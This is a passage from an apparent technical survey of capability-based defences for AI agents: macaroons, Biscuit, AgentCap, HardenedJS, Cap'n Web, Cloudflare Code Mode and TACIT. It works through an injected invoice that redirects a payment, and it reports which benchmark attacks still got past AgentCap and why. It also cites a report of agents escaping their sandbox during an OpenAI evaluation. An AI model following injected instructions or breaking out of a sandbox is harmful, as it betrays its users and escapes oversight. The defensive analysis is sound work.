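*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that hostile tool results may cause an update to relax those policies. The solver now prevents updates from relaxing them silently, but it can't detect whether the original policy was too broad. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs, so they left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent to a different but legitimate hotel.

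### Tying approval to the exact call

After a gate approves one call, the host may run another. The arguments could change between the check and the execution, or the host could repeat a payment after a network failure. *tool_use Is Not invoke()* (Das, 2026) proposes a way to prevent this. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, and it expires on 28 February 2027. Anyone can submit such a draft, and submission doesn't imply IETF support.

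Das starts from the premise that a tool call isn't a capability, though most hosts run it as if it were one. Under the proposal, the host waits until the model has finished writing the call, then puts the arguments into a standard form and hashes them. The standard form gives the same JSON the same hash regardless of field order. If the rules allow the call, the enforcing code issues a single-use authority for that hash. Just before running the tool, the code hashes the actual arguments again, refuses the call if the hash differs, and marks the authority as used.

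If the model requests a search and a payment together, approval of the search doesn't cover the payment. The authority also records the server's address, so another server that offers a tool with the same name can't receive the call. For a browser agent, the hash covers the form values about to be submitted, because the model's description of its click could be wrong.

This makes the executed call match the approved one, but the approval itself can still be wrong. The enforcing code can hash the fraudster's account number just as it would the supplier's. Das also wants the host to record whether each instruction came from the user or from something the agent read, and to refuse actions such as sending an email because retrieved text asked for it. With the altered invoice, the source of the instruction would often be hard to determine, because the employee did ask for a payment and only the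 account number came from the fraudster.

### Macaroons: permission in a chain of hashes

Das's authority stays with the host that issued it. Other designs put permission into a token that one program can restrict and pass to another. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a well-known version called a macaroon, a bearer token with a list of conditions, or caveats, that must all hold when somebody uses it.

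Macaroons rely on HMAC, a keyed hash that takes a secret key and a message and produces a short string. Anyone with the key can compute the string, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the key from the string.

Suppose the bank keeps a secret key K and issues the firm a macaroon for payments from its account. The firm's host restricts it to one supplier and one amount, then gives it to a payment program, which adds a deadline:

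```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "macaroon 7041")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "account = the paper supplier's")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount <= 2000")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time < 17:00 today")
```

The bank computes `s0` and sends it to the host with the identifier, "macaroon 7041". To add a caveat, the host hashes the caveat's text with the current hash as the key, which requires neither K nor contact with the bank. After adding two caveats, the host gives the payment program the identifier, both caveats and `s2`, but not the earlier hashes. The payment program adds the deadline in the same way, and the final macaroon contains the identifier, the three caveats and `s3`.

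When the bank receives this macaroon with a payment request, it looks up K, recomputes all four lines and compares the result with `s3`. It then checks each caveat against the request. A payment of 1,840 to the paper supplier at noon succeeds, and a payment to the fraudster fails.

To remove the limit of 2,000, the payment program would need a macaroon whose last hash follows from `s1` without that caveat, but it has only `s2` and `s3`. To get `s1`, it would have to reverse HMAC or guess a value of 128 bits or more. Adding a caveat that permits 5,000 wouldn't help, because the bank would still enforce the limit of 2,000. The host can make a broader macaroon at any time because it still has `s0`.

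A caveat can also require proof from another service. The firm could require fresh confirmation from its accounting system that somebody has approved the invoice, and the bank would refuse the macaroon without it. Birgisson and colleagues suggest using such a service to revoke macaroons, as an alternative to making them expire within seconds.

If a macaroon leaks, its caveats limit the damage. A thief who got hold of the one in the example above could only pay the paper supplier, up to 2,000 at a time, until five o'clock. A caveat can also tie the macaroon to one network address. If the string might end up in a model's context, a macaroon is therefore considerably safer than an ordinary bearer token with access to the whole account.

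### Biscuit's public keys

Only the bank can verify the macaroon, because verification requires K. If the firm wanted its own gateway to check macaroons before forwarding them, the bank would have to share K, and the gateway could then create macaroons for any payment.

Biscuit, a later token format, avoids this with public-key signatures. The bank signs the first block of the token with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. The token also carries a temporary private key, which the holder can use to sign a new block of restrictions. When adding a block, the holder creates another temporary key for the next holder and discards the old one. Anyone who removes the last block needs the discarded key to make the remaining token usable. A holder can also seal a Biscuit so that nobody can add more blocks.

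A Biscuit's conditions are written in a form of Datalog, a logic language that can express more complex rules than a simple list. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts the project, lists a reference implementation in Rust and versions for Java, Haskell, Python and JavaScript. Macaroons are simpler and require less computation. Birgisson and colleagues say that efficiency and ease of adoption are macaroons' only real advantages over earlier public-key systems.

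Researchers have begun to use these formats for teams of agents. In *CAPMAS* (2026), an orchestrating agent holds a macaroon that grants access to several parts of a company's data, and restricts it to the projects database before giving it to a subagent. With an ordinary identity token, the subagent would also get the user's access to personnel records.

*Attenuating Agent Tokens* (2026), another individual draft at the IETF, would add similar tokens to OAuth. It argues that contacting an authorization server at every delegation is impractical for agents that make many calls in quick succession. Each token lists tools and limits on their arguments, and its holder can derive another token offline with equal or narrower limits. The format builds on RFC 9396, the standard for structured permissions that could have tied the firm's payment to a single account.

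*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) instead keeps the issuer involved through a broker, about 160 lines of Python, that issues a narrower token for each delegation and checks it on every tool call. In the paper's test, the broker blocked a confused deputy attack, token theft, privilege escalation and a compromised subagent, all of which succeeded against the default setup. The published results give only one outcome for each type of attack, so they don't show how often variations would succeed.

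### AgentCap: a gate that issues tokens

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) combines a gate with signed tokens called capabilities. The model proposes a call and states its purpose, such as paying a bill. A wrapper around the tools sends this request to a policy engine, which may issue a token. A gateway checks the token and passes the call to the tool's MCP server.

For the small firm, a rule adapted from the paper's banking policy might be:

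```
grant send_payment {
  action:        write
  resource:      "bank_account/transfers"
  intent:        [pay_bill]
  trust:         >= 0.8
  requires:      [get_balance]
  ttl:           30s
  budget:        1
  bound_params:  [account]
}
```

The resulting token would last 30 seconds and work for one call. It identifies the agent, the session, the action, the resource and the stated purpose. It also contains its own identifier, its issue and expiry times, the call budget, the agent's trust score, the permissions the agent must already hold, the groups of permissions that can't be combined, and a reference to the audit log. The policy engine signs all of this, so any change invalidates the token.

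The engine issues a token only if seven conditions hold:

- AgentCap hasn't put the agent in a sandbox for suspicious behaviour;
- the requested permission exists in the catalogue;
- the protected arguments come from an acceptable source;
- the policy permits the stated purpose;
- the agent's trust score is high enough;
- the agent already has any permissions that this one requires;
- the new permission wouldn't form a forbidden combination with others in the session.

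The condition on sources is the main defence against the fraudster. The policy's author labels the user's request and selected application fields as trusted, and free text from documents and emails as untrusted. AgentCap records whether each value came from a trusted or an untrusted source. The model can state an innocent purpose for the fraudulent payment, because it was asked to pay a bill. But the new account number appears only in the invoice, so the engine refuses to issue a token. If the model uses the account from a trusted field in the firm's accounting system, the payment can go ahead. An honest supplier's new account would also fail the check until the employee typed it in or somebody updated the trusted record.

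The trust score may let an attacker who can't steal the firm's money stop it from paying its bills. The score starts at 0.8 by default, and each refusal or other anomaly reduces it by 30%. After three anomalies in a row it is 0.274, and AgentCap puts the agent in a sandbox. Each normal result closes only 1% of the gap to 1. A single refusal would reduce the score to 0.56, and under the payment rule above, the agent would need 79 normal results before it could pay anybody again. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested 23 combinations of settings, and the legitimate request succeeded in each one, but they didn't test deliberate disruption.

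### What AgentCap's results show

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran the full AgentDojo benchmark, which has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 cases that combine a task with an attack. They also used all 1,054 attacks from InjecAgent, another benchmark of injected instructions, and built 51 attack-free cases from its tasks. The last column of the table shows the drop in completed tasks when there was no attack.

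| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without → with AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, without → with | Loss without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0.00% | 75.68% → 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0.00% | 72.96% → 65.37% | 5.9 points |

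Successful attacks fell sharply in every row. But each condition was run only once, so the smaller differences in completed tasks may be due to chance. For example, the 3.1-point loss on AgentDojo is three tasks out of 97.

The attacks that still worked with GPT-4o fell into three groups. Some only aimed to influence the agent's written reply, which a gate on tools can't prevent. Others used an argument that the policy didn't protect. The rest used a protected value from a field that the policy's author had forgotten to label as untrusted. The paper treats the policy's author as trusted, and AgentCap can't compensate for an incorrect label.

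AgentCap also did better than Progent on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o, it completed 78.35% of tasks without an attack and 74.88% under attack, while Progent completed 68.04% and 59.64%. The comparison isn't quite even, because Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's policies by hand from the tools and the benchmark's task descriptions, and finalized them before the runs. Progent had to generate a policy from each request as it arrived, and often blocked legitimate arguments that its policy didn't cover. A company writing AgentCap policies for its own agents wouldn't know every future task in advance.

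One controlled test helps separate the effect of the source checks from that of the token's expiry and call limit. AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls in the scenario. A simpler system that enforced only an expiry time and a call limit admitted eight calls before reaching the limit, because neither restriction stops a harmful call while the permission is still valid.

AgentCap added less than 0.2 milliseconds to each check, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The paper also describes an analyser that checks a policy for mistakes before anyone uses it. In a customer-service policy, the analyser found that an agent could never get permission to delete a customer, because the rule required another permission that it forbade the agent to hold at the same time.

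### Whether these tokens are capabilities

An AgentCap token is unforgeable and carries permission, like a capability, but it doesn't meet the strict definition because the agent doesn't use it to designate a resource. The model first names a tool and an account without a token, and the wrapper then requests a token for that call. Hardy's solution eliminated such names. An agent behind AgentCap can still name any resource, so protection comes from the policy engine's decision. The token records that decision so that the gateway can check it.

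The token doesn't designate the payee either, because its resource is `bank_account/transfers` and it has no field for the account number. The policy engine checks where the account number came from before issuing the token. But when the paper describes how the gateway compares the token with the call, it mentions only the action and resource. If a faulty wrapper changed the account number between these two checks, neither would detect it, but Das's hash of the arguments would.

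Delegation has a similar limitation. When one agent passes permission to another, the new token must have the same action and the same resource. The call budget and lifetime can stay the same or shrink, and the number of further delegations must fall:

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

Here a is the action, r the resource, b the budget, e the expiry time and d the number of delegations remaining. The delegating agent can also limit the sequence of actions. But a supervisor with permission for bank transfers can't give a worker permission to pay only the paper supplier, though a macaroon could do this with a single caveat. Attenuation in Miller's sense includes narrowing the resource, so AgentCap supports only part of it.

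None of this makes AgentCap less effective on the benchmarks. A supporter could reasonably say that the firm cares whether the fraudster gets paid, not whether the token meets a definition from 1966. But the difference matters when the policy has a gap, because an agent that can name every account relies on the rules to block the wrong payments. An agent that holds only a reference to one supplier can't request a payment to anyone else, even if a rule is missing.

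Macaroons are an intermediate case. Caveats can restrict a macaroon to one account, but the payment request still names an account separately, as with Miller and colleagues' keys. A host that attaches whichever macaroon fits the model's call loses the benefit of that restriction, just as it would with narrow access tokens. If the token determined the payee and the call had no account field, the host could not make that mistake.

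### Semgrep's proposal for agents that ask

AgentCap requests a token after the model has proposed a call. In January 2026, Semgrep proposed that an agent should instead ask for permission at the start of a task, before it reads anything hostile. The proposal was for Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents from different developers send each other work.

A server would first publish the permissions it can grant, such as `fs:read` for reading files. An agent that has to summarize a company's quarterly reports would request `fs:read` for the folder `/reports/2025-Q1/`, with a purpose and an expiry time. The server would return a token limited to what the agent asked for, what the server offers and what its policy allows. Every later call would have to refer to it:

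```
{"name": "read_file",
 "arguments": {"path": "/reports/2025-Q1/summary.txt"},
 "capabilityId": "cap_7f3a9b"}
```

If a report contains an instruction to delete all files and the agent tries to follow it, the server refuses because the agent has no permission that covers deletion. To involve a subagent, the agent would ask the server for a weaker token, such as one that only allows reading `summary.txt`. Unlike AgentCap's delegation rule, this allows the new token to cover a smaller resource than the original. The proposal doesn't specify a token format, so a server could use macaroons, Biscuits, signed identity tokens or references to its own table.

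The proposal's main strength is its order of events, but many tasks don't fit that order. An agent that must pay whatever is due has to read the invoices before it knows which payments to request, and by then the fraudster's line is in its context. The call above also names the file separately from the token, so the token is again closer to a key than to a strict capability. The version Semgrep put forward for discussion on GitHub goes further by having agents refer to resources by handle rather than by path.

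Semgrep planned for gradual adoption. Servers would first advertise permissions, then accept tokens without requiring them, and finally reject calls without tokens. During the middle phase, a call without a token would still use the old ambient authority, so a narrow token would not restrict a misled agent if the host also let it make calls without one.

The proposal seems to have made little progress. The surviving copy of the GitHub discussion has only one comment, and by late August 2026 A2A had reached version 1.0.0 without an equivalent exchange. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a post from AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds agent identity tools, notes that neither A2A nor AGNTCY's own identity system specifies what happens when an agent needs authority it doesn't have. Semgrep's permission request would have covered this case.

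AGNTCY connects the gap to an OpenAI security evaluation in which agents trying to complete a benchmark escaped their sandbox through a previously unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face's systems. It argues that tying authority to the agent rather than the task made this possible, but a procedure for requesting permission wouldn't have fixed the flaw.

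## Live objects in a sandbox: Endo, Cap'n Web and Cloudflare's Code Mode

A macaroon restricted to one account helps only if the host attaches it to the right call. A programming language offers a simpler arrangement, in which a variable can refer to an object that pays one account. Calling the object's `pay` method both selects the account and uses the permission to pay it. Developers of object-capability systems therefore suggest that the model write a short program instead of a series of tool calls. The host runs the program in a sandbox with no outside access by default and adds only the objects the task needs.

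### Why let the model write code

If a sandbox contains no object for the payroll folder, the program running in it cannot express a request for payroll files, even if the developer never thought about that folder. Developers can also restrict an object with ordinary code, without learning a policy language.

In *Code Mode*, a September 2025 post from the network company Cloudflare, Varda and Pai add that models should be better at writing code than at making tool calls, because they have seen code from millions of open-source projects but only a small, contrived set of tool calls. A program can also feed the result of one call straight into the next, whereas a model making separate tool calls has to read each result and copy out the parts it needs. Varda and Pai report that agents handled more tools, and more complex ones, by writing code, but they give no figures. Their first argument may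 weaken as companies train models on more tool calls, though the second doesn't depend on training.

They also compare giving the sandbox objects with filtering its network traffic. The person writing a filter may struggle to tell which traffic a service needs, and the model has to guess what the filter will block. With an object, both that person and the model can see from its methods what the program may do.

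Objects also help with a case that defeated the payment tool bound to one supplier. If an employee asks the assistant to "pay everything due this week", the host can turn each approved bill in the accounting system into an object with a `pay` method and give the program a list of them:

```
for (const bill of billsDue) {
  await bill.pay();
}
```

Paying thirty bills takes no more code than paying one, and the model doesn't write any account numbers or amounts. The host should still choose which bills go on the list, since a misleading invoice could sway the model.

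### HardenedJS: frozen built-ins and compartments

Ordinary JavaScript is poorly suited to running untrusted code because all the code in a program shares built-in objects such as `Array`, and any of it can change them. For example, the model's program could replace the function that adds an item to a list. The next time the host's code adds its bank connection to a list, the replacement function receives the connection and can keep it, so the model's program has a reference that nobody meant to give it.

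HardenedJS is a restricted form of JavaScript that prevents this. Its three parts are lockdown, harden and compartment, according to Conffab's recorded talk *Hardened JavaScript*.

Calling `lockdown()` freezes the shared built-ins, so no code can replace their functions afterwards. Websites can patch new features into old browsers by changing built-ins, but software that does so has to run before the lockdown.

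`harden()` freezes an object the developer wrote, along with everything reachable through its properties. The recipient can call its functions but can't replace them. *Secure EcmaScript (SES)*, the documentation for the library that implements HardenedJS, gives the example of a counter. Its `inc` function can't change, but each call still adds one to a private variable, so a hardened object can keep a running total that its caller can't reset.

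A compartment is a separate environment for running code, with its own set of global names. According to HardenedJS's website, lockdown doesn't remove powerful objects from the original environment. The developer protects them by running untrusted code in a compartment and choosing which objects to put there. If the developer doesn't include a network function, names like `fetch` refer to nothing inside the compartment, and the code can't use the network.

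Here is the earlier single-supplier payment tool rewritten as an object, with a limit on total payments:

```
function makePayee(bank, supplier, limit) {
  const account = supplier.accountOnFile;
  let left = limit;
  return harden({
    async pay(amount) {
      if (typeof amount !== "number" ||
          !(amount > 0 && amount <= left)) {
        throw new Error("amount outside the limit");
      }
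      left -= amount;
      await bank.pay(account, amount);
      return "paid the account on file";
    },
  });
}

const paperSupplier = makePayee(bank, records.paper, 2000);
const sandbox = new Compartment({
  globals: harden({ paperSupplier }),
  __options__: true,
});
await sandbox.evaluate(codeFromModel);
```

To pay the invoice, the model writes `paperSupplier.pay(1840)`. If the fraudster's line misleads it into writing `bank.pay("the fraudster's", 1840)`, the program stops with an error because `bank` is not defined inside the compartment. The `pay` function uses the bank connection, but JavaScript callers cannot read a function's private variables.

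Several details of the wrapper matter:

- It copies the account number when the host creates the object, so a later change to the supplier's record doesn't redirect the payment. The host still has to create the object before the model can edit that record.
- It reduces the remaining limit before contacting the bank. Otherwise, a program could start several payments at once and have each one pass the check against the full 2,000. A payment that fails therefore still uses up part of the limit.
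- It returns a sentence instead of the bank's own reply. A reply that contained the connection object would hand the program everything the wrapper had withheld.
- It insists that the amount be a number. A tool call's arguments are plain data, but a program can pass an object that yields 1 when the wrapper checks it and 90,000 when the bank reads it.

The wrapper therefore needs as much care as a gate's rules, although it is short enough for a reviewer to read in full.

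A compartment can't stop an endless loop in the model's program, which would freeze the host too because they share a thread. To be able to stop such a program, the host has to run it in a separate process or worker. WASI gives compiled programs a starting point similar to a compartment's.

### Endo's plan for an agent

Endo is a platform built on HardenedJS. Its Pet Dæmon, a background program, runs confined programs in separate workers and stores the references they hold. In *Create Endo AI Agent Capp*, an issue in the project's tracker, Kris Kowal proposes a plugin that would connect a language model to Endo.

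The agent would start with a few powers. It could store references under names, exchange mail with the user, ask for more references and save the ones it received. It could also run code in one worker. It would even have to request its connection to the language model, in the form of a web address and a credential for the model service.

The names are pet names, which the holder of a reference chooses, like the names in a phone's contact list. Suppose the user gives the agent the payments object from the example above. The agent could save it as `paper`, and the model's code could then use that name. Another agent might use `paper` for a printer, or have no such entry. A fraudster who learns the name and puts it in an email gains nothing, because Endo looks it up among the agent's own references.

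The first agent can share the object with a second only by sending the reference itself, which the second then saves under a name it chooses. This matches Miller's rule that access spreads only by introduction. The model works with readable names, so it never has to copy a long random string.

Under the plan, the plugin turns the model's code into a request to run it, which the user sees. The user can then stop a bad program, but will find the code hard to judge if they can't read JavaScript.

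Kowal's entry is a proposal, and its sections for security considerations and a test plan are empty. It reports no trials of how reliably a model would use its pet names, how many tasks the model would complete, or how often injected text would lead the model to misuse a reference it properly held. The argument for Endo's confinement is based on the design of the language, but only experiments could show how useful an agent would be inside that confinement.

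### Cap'n Web: references across a network

A reference in a compartment works only within one program, but most of what an agent acts on is on other companies' computers. Cloudflare's *Cap'n Web* (2025) introduced a JavaScript library of the same name that extends object references over a network connection. The library is for remote procedure calls (RPC), in which a program calls a function on another machine much as it would call a local one.

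When a program sends plain data, such as a date or a list of names, the recipient gets a copy. If it sends a function or a specially marked object, the recipient gets a stub, a local stand-in for the original. Calling the stub sends a message back to the machine that holds the original, and the code runs there. The firm's host could therefore send the payments object to a program on another machine while keeping the bank connection on its own.

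Each end of the connection keeps a table of the objects it has exposed to the other, with a number for each. Cloudflare compares these numbers to file descriptors. The numbers have meaning only on that connection, and neither end reuses one while the connection lasts.

Cloudflare's example of a login shows how this works. At the start, the client can reach only the server's main object, number 0, which offers an `authenticate` method. The client sends three messages and gets one back:

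```
to server:    ["push", ["pipeline", 0, "authenticate", ["the firm's key"]]]
to server:    ["push", ["pipeline", 1, "whoami", []]]
to server:    ["pull", 2]
from server:  ["resolve", 2, "the small firm"]
```

The first message calls `authenticate` with the firm's key. If the key is valid, the server creates a session object for the firm and enters it in the table as number 1. The second message calls `whoami` on whatever number 1 turns out to be, and the server stores the result as number 2. The third message requests result 2.

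The client can send all three messages without waiting, because it knows in advance which numbers the server will assign. Cloudflare calls this promise pipelining, and it saves a trip across the network for every step in the chain. Pipelining doesn't weaken the check, because although anyone can write the number 1, entry 1 never becomes a session if the server rejects the key, and the call to `whoami` then fails too.

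In a conventional design, the client sends its key with every call, and the server's author has to remember to check it in every function. Here, the functions that need a login belong to the session object, so a client that hasn't logged in has no object to call them on. The author can still expose a private function by mistakenly attaching it to the main object, where every client can call it.

The firm's key is still a bearer token, so anyone who copies the first message from a log can log in as the firm. The numbers in the later messages are useless on any other connection.

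A holder can restrict a stub without the server's permission by wrapping it in another object and passing on the wrapper instead. The wrapper still has to check its arguments, because Cap'n Web doesn't check types at runtime, even if the developer declared them in TypeScript.

The machine that owns an object can't detect whether the other side is still using it, so a stub keeps the original in memory, as the reference site sysdesign-wiki notes. A program on a long connection should therefore dispose of each stub when it has finished with it. Disposing of a stub gives up only the holder's own access. To revoke someone else's access, the owner needs a forwarding object like Alice's or has to close the connection, which breaks every reference on it. In Cap'n Web's batch mode, which suits quick requests over ordinary HTTP, references break as soon as the batch finishes.

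This makes stubs harder to steal than MCP handles, but also harder to reuse later. A user can reopen a saved chat and continue using an old `basket_id`, but a saved stub number would be useless, so the program would have to log in and obtain the object again.

### Code Mode: one tool that runs programs

Cloudflare's Code Mode applies some of these ideas to existing tools. Varda and Pai's original version fetched each MCP server's tool list and converted it into a TypeScript interface, with the tools' descriptions as comments. The model read the interface and wrote a program that used it.

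In March 2026, Cloudflare (2026) released version 0.2.1 of its Code Mode package, which can wrap an existing MCP server so that each of the server's tools becomes a method. The 27 August 2026 version of Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* still labels the product experimental and warns that changes may break existing software.

In the current standard setup, the model sees a single tool, `codemode`, with a single argument, the code to run. The host sets up a connector for each outside service, and each connector appears in the sandbox as an object such as `github` or `stripe`. The model's first program can search for suitable methods and ask for their types, so that thousands of tool descriptions don't fill the model's input. Its next program does the work:

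```
async () => {
  const open = await github.list_pull_requests({
    owner: "small-firm", repo: "website", state: "open",
  });
  return open.length;
}
```

Cloudflare runs each program in a new isolate, a lightweight JavaScript environment that starts in a few milliseconds, and discards the isolate afterwards. By default, the program can't open network connections, and the host stops it after 60 seconds. When the program calls `list_pull_requests`, the host adds the access token and contacts GitHub. The host doesn't pass the token into the sandbox, so the model can't write code that leaks it unless a tool's result contains it.

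The list of pull requests doesn't have to enter the model's input either, since the program returns only a count. This could help against prompt injection, because the model never reads any hostile text in the pull requests. The protection disappears if the program returns the text for the model to summarize. Code Mode doesn't track where the program sends such text, though some research systems check where generated code sends it, either before the code runs or during execution.

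A connector method can also require a person's approval. The host then stops the program, shows the user the method and its arguments, and, after approval, runs the same program again from the beginning. Calls that already succeeded return their recorded results instead of running again. If the method or its arguments differ at any recorded step of the second run, the host ends the run with an error. An approval therefore covers only the call the user saw, as in Das's draft.

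### What a connector grants

A connector covers a whole server or service, and its methods correspond to individual tools, but neither is tied to a particular resource. In the program above, `github` is an object that the code can't forge, but the repository name, `website`, is a string. A misled model can therefore write another repository's name, and the connector will use the host's token to read that repository if the token has access to it.

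A model misled by the altered invoice can also write a two-line program that changes the paper supplier's account and pays it, just as it could with separate MCP calls. Cloudflare's *Code Mode MCP server patterns* warns developers: "Code execution does not replace authorization." They have to check permissions in the tools or in the host's code.

Some connectors grant more access than their list of methods suggests. Cloudflare's *Code Mode API reference* describes a connector that creates one method for each operation in a company's published web API. The connector also always includes a `request` method that accepts any path, so a developer who wants to withhold an operation must also block it in `request`.

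Cloudflare's MCP server for its own API takes this furthest. Tomé and Curry say in *Code Mode*, a company broadcast, that it reaches more than 2,500 endpoints through two tools. One tool searches the API's description, and the other runs code with a `request` function that already has the user's authority. That function is a live object in a sandbox with no network access, but it gives the program about as much ambient authority as a login would. The advantage is that the model needs only about 1,000 tokens, the units of text it processes, to learn how to use the whole API.

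The record that makes approvals possible is another obstacle to fine-grained references. Code Mode stores arguments and results as text so that it can replay them, and by default the run fails if it can't store a result this way. A connector method therefore can't simply return a live object for one repository or one bill, as a Cap'n Web server can. For values too large to store, the documentation suggests saving the data elsewhere and passing a small reference such as a file path, which is again a name that anyone can type.

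### Bindings for a single resource

Developers who want narrower objects can use the layer underneath. A binding is an object that the host places in a sandbox to represent a resource, and its methods run on the host's side. Cloudflare's *Bindings* gives the example of an agent that posts to a chat room. The developer writes a class with one method, `post`, and the host creates a binding from it with three fixed values: the room, the key for the chat service and the name the agent posts under. The model's code can call `post("Hello!")`, but it can't choose another room, see the key or post under a different name.

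The firm's payments object fits this pattern closely:

```
export class Payee extends WorkerEntrypoint {
  async pay(amount) {
    const { account, limit } = this.ctx.props;
    if (typeof amount !== "number" ||
        !(amount > 0 && amount <= limit)) {
      throw new Error("amount outside the limit");
    }
    await payFromFirm(this.env.BANK_KEY, account, amount);
    return "paid the account on file";
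  }
}
```

The host creates one binding per supplier and sets `account` and `limit` each time. This version applies the limit to each payment separately. A running total would have to go in a database, because the host may handle successive calls with different copies of the class.

Cloudflare's documentation describes these bindings in the same terms as Miller's work. A binding has no global identifier, and the only way to get one is to be given it. So a binding can be as narrow as a single chat room or bank account, but somebody has to write the class that limits it to that.

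That code can have gaps. Another of Cloudflare's examples gives each customer a private section of a shared data store by putting the customer's ID and a colon in front of every key. If customer IDs could contain colons, customer `7` could ask for the key `2:settings` and get the `settings` of customer `7:2`, even though the binding is unforgeable.

Existing software often expects to make web requests instead of calling methods on a binding. Cloudflare's *Egress control* describes a gateway for such software that receives every request from the sandbox and adds the right credentials. In the sample code, the gateway attaches the host's token to any request for `api.example.com`, whatever its path. The gateway therefore supplies the authority for a name chosen by the program, as Hardy's compiler did. Cloudflare recommends blocking the network and using bindings wherever the software permits.

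### The test applied

| Question | Object in a HardenedJS compartment | Cap'n Web stub | Code Mode connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the program use to designate the resource? | A variable that refers to it | A variable, sent as a number valid on one connection | An object for the service, plus text such as a repository's name |
| Whose authority does the action use? | The authority built into the object | The authority built into the object at the other end | The credentials that the host keeps for the service |
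| Can someone forge the designation? | No | No | Not the object, but anyone can type the text |
| Can a holder narrow it? | Yes, with a wrapper | Yes, with a wrapper | Only for other code in the same program; the host's developer can remove or restrict methods |
| Can a holder pass it on? | Yes | Yes, as an argument or a result | Only within the program |
| Can the giver revoke it? | Through a forwarding object | Through a forwarding object or by closing the connection | Yes, because every call goes through the host |

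A Workers binding for one resource is similar to the systems in the first two columns in how it handles designation and forgery. Code Mode's connectors are closer on both points to the frameworks that look up tools by name, though Code Mode provides a much better place to run the code between calls.

### How widely developers use them

Object capabilities are common in parts of software that users never see. Cloudflare points out that Android and Chrome connect their sandboxed parts with similar systems, called Binder and Mojo. Outside AI, the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask uses HardenedJS to isolate add-ons, and the blockchain company Agoric runs contracts in it.

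Cap'n Web is much newer. Cloudflare called it highly experimental at release but was already using it in Wrangler, its command-line tool for developers. There, it lets programs being tested on a developer's machine call services in production.

The practice of having models call tools by writing code has spread further than the object-capability ideas behind it. In another Cloudflare post, *Code Mode*, Carey notes that Anthropic arrived at the same pattern independently, and presents it mainly as a way to save space in the model's input. A developer can get that saving with a few lines of code that connect a whole service, whereas an object limited to paying one supplier needs its own class.

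## Code checked before or while it runs: TACIT and CaMeL

A narrow object limits what a program can do, but not where it sends the text it reads. Suppose the small firm's assistant needs one object to read the payroll folder and another to send email. A program that holds both can read the October salaries and email them to a supplier. A sandbox won't stop it, because the host meant to allow both operations.

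Two research systems also track the data. TACIT uses a compiler to check a program before it runs, and CaMeL uses an interpreter to check a program while it runs.

### A compiler between the model and its tools

TACIT comes from EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. As Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, a host connects to it like any other MCP server. The model sends Scala 3 code as the argument of an ordinary tool call. TACIT compiles the code with extra checks and runs it only if it passes. Otherwise the model gets the compiler's error messages and can try again.

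Capabilities in TACIT are ordinary objects, as in Miller's model. The compiler also records, in the type of each value, which capabilities that value can reach. This record is the value's capture set. Suppose a program holds an object called `note` that can write to one file, and defines this function:

`(text: String) => note.write(text)`

Its type is `String ->{note} Unit`. The function takes a string, returns nothing useful (`Unit`) and uses `note`, the only member of the capture set in braces. A function of type `String -> Unit` has an empty capture set. It can't use any capability, so it can't write a file or contact a server. Programmers call such a function pure. The compiler works out most capture sets and rejects code that uses a capability its type doesn't declare.

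HardenedJS has no equivalent of capture sets, which let the host require a function that only computes. Once a program in a HardenedJS compartment has an object, the host can determine what a given function will do with it only by reading or running the code.

### Access that ends with a block

To work with files, a program requests a capability for a directory and uses it inside a block:

```
requestFileSystem("/invoices") {
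  val note = access("summary.txt")
  note.write("Paper supplier: 1,840")
}
```

The capability stops working when the block returns. A program might try to keep it by returning a function that reads a file later:

```
val later = requestFileSystem("/invoices") {
  val file = access("paper-09.txt")
  () => file.read()
}
later()
```

The returned function would need `file` in its capture set, and `file` depends on the directory's capability. That capability exists only inside the block, so the type of the block's result can't refer to it, and the compiler rejects the program. In one benchmark run, a model made this mistake by trying to return a list of file objects. TACIT never starts a program that contains a late call, whereas Portico, the system that withdrew handles during a coding task, had to refuse each one as it arrived.

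The types don't determine which directory the program gets, though. The model writes `/invoices` as a string and then writes a path inside the block, so a misled model can still open the wrong invoice. According to Glama's *TACIT*, a copy of the project's instructions on a site that lists MCP servers, the server's settings list the directories a program may request. Without a list, the server allows only the directory it started in. The program also names the network hosts and commands it wants, and the settings can restrict these too.

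### Data that the model can use but not read

If the firm marks the payroll folder as secret, TACIT returns the contents of its files in a wrapper called `Classified`. The program can't remove the wrapper. It can give the wrapper a function to apply to the text, but the function must be pure:

```
val salaries = readClassified("payroll/october.txt")
salaries.map(text => text.length)        // accepted
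salaries.map(text => note.write(text))   // rejected
```

The first function computes a number, and the result comes back wrapped too. The second uses `note`, so its capture set isn't empty and the compiler rejects it. The compiler also rejects a function that prints the text, because printing requires a capability too.

If the program prints the wrapper, the model sees `Classified(****)` while the user's terminal shows the real content. An employee can therefore ask for the total of the October salaries and read the answer, and the company that runs the model never receives it. The value stays wrapped in later turns.

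Pure functions can't summarize a contract, so TACIT also offers a second language model, which the firm runs itself and trusts with its secrets. The program sends this model wrapped text and gets wrapped text back.

Recent versions of TACIT also let a program send wrapped data to an approved network host. A program can use this to log in to a service with a key that the model can't read. The protection now also depends on the list of approved hosts, since a program could send the payroll data to a host that was added carelessly.

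### What the guarantee depends on

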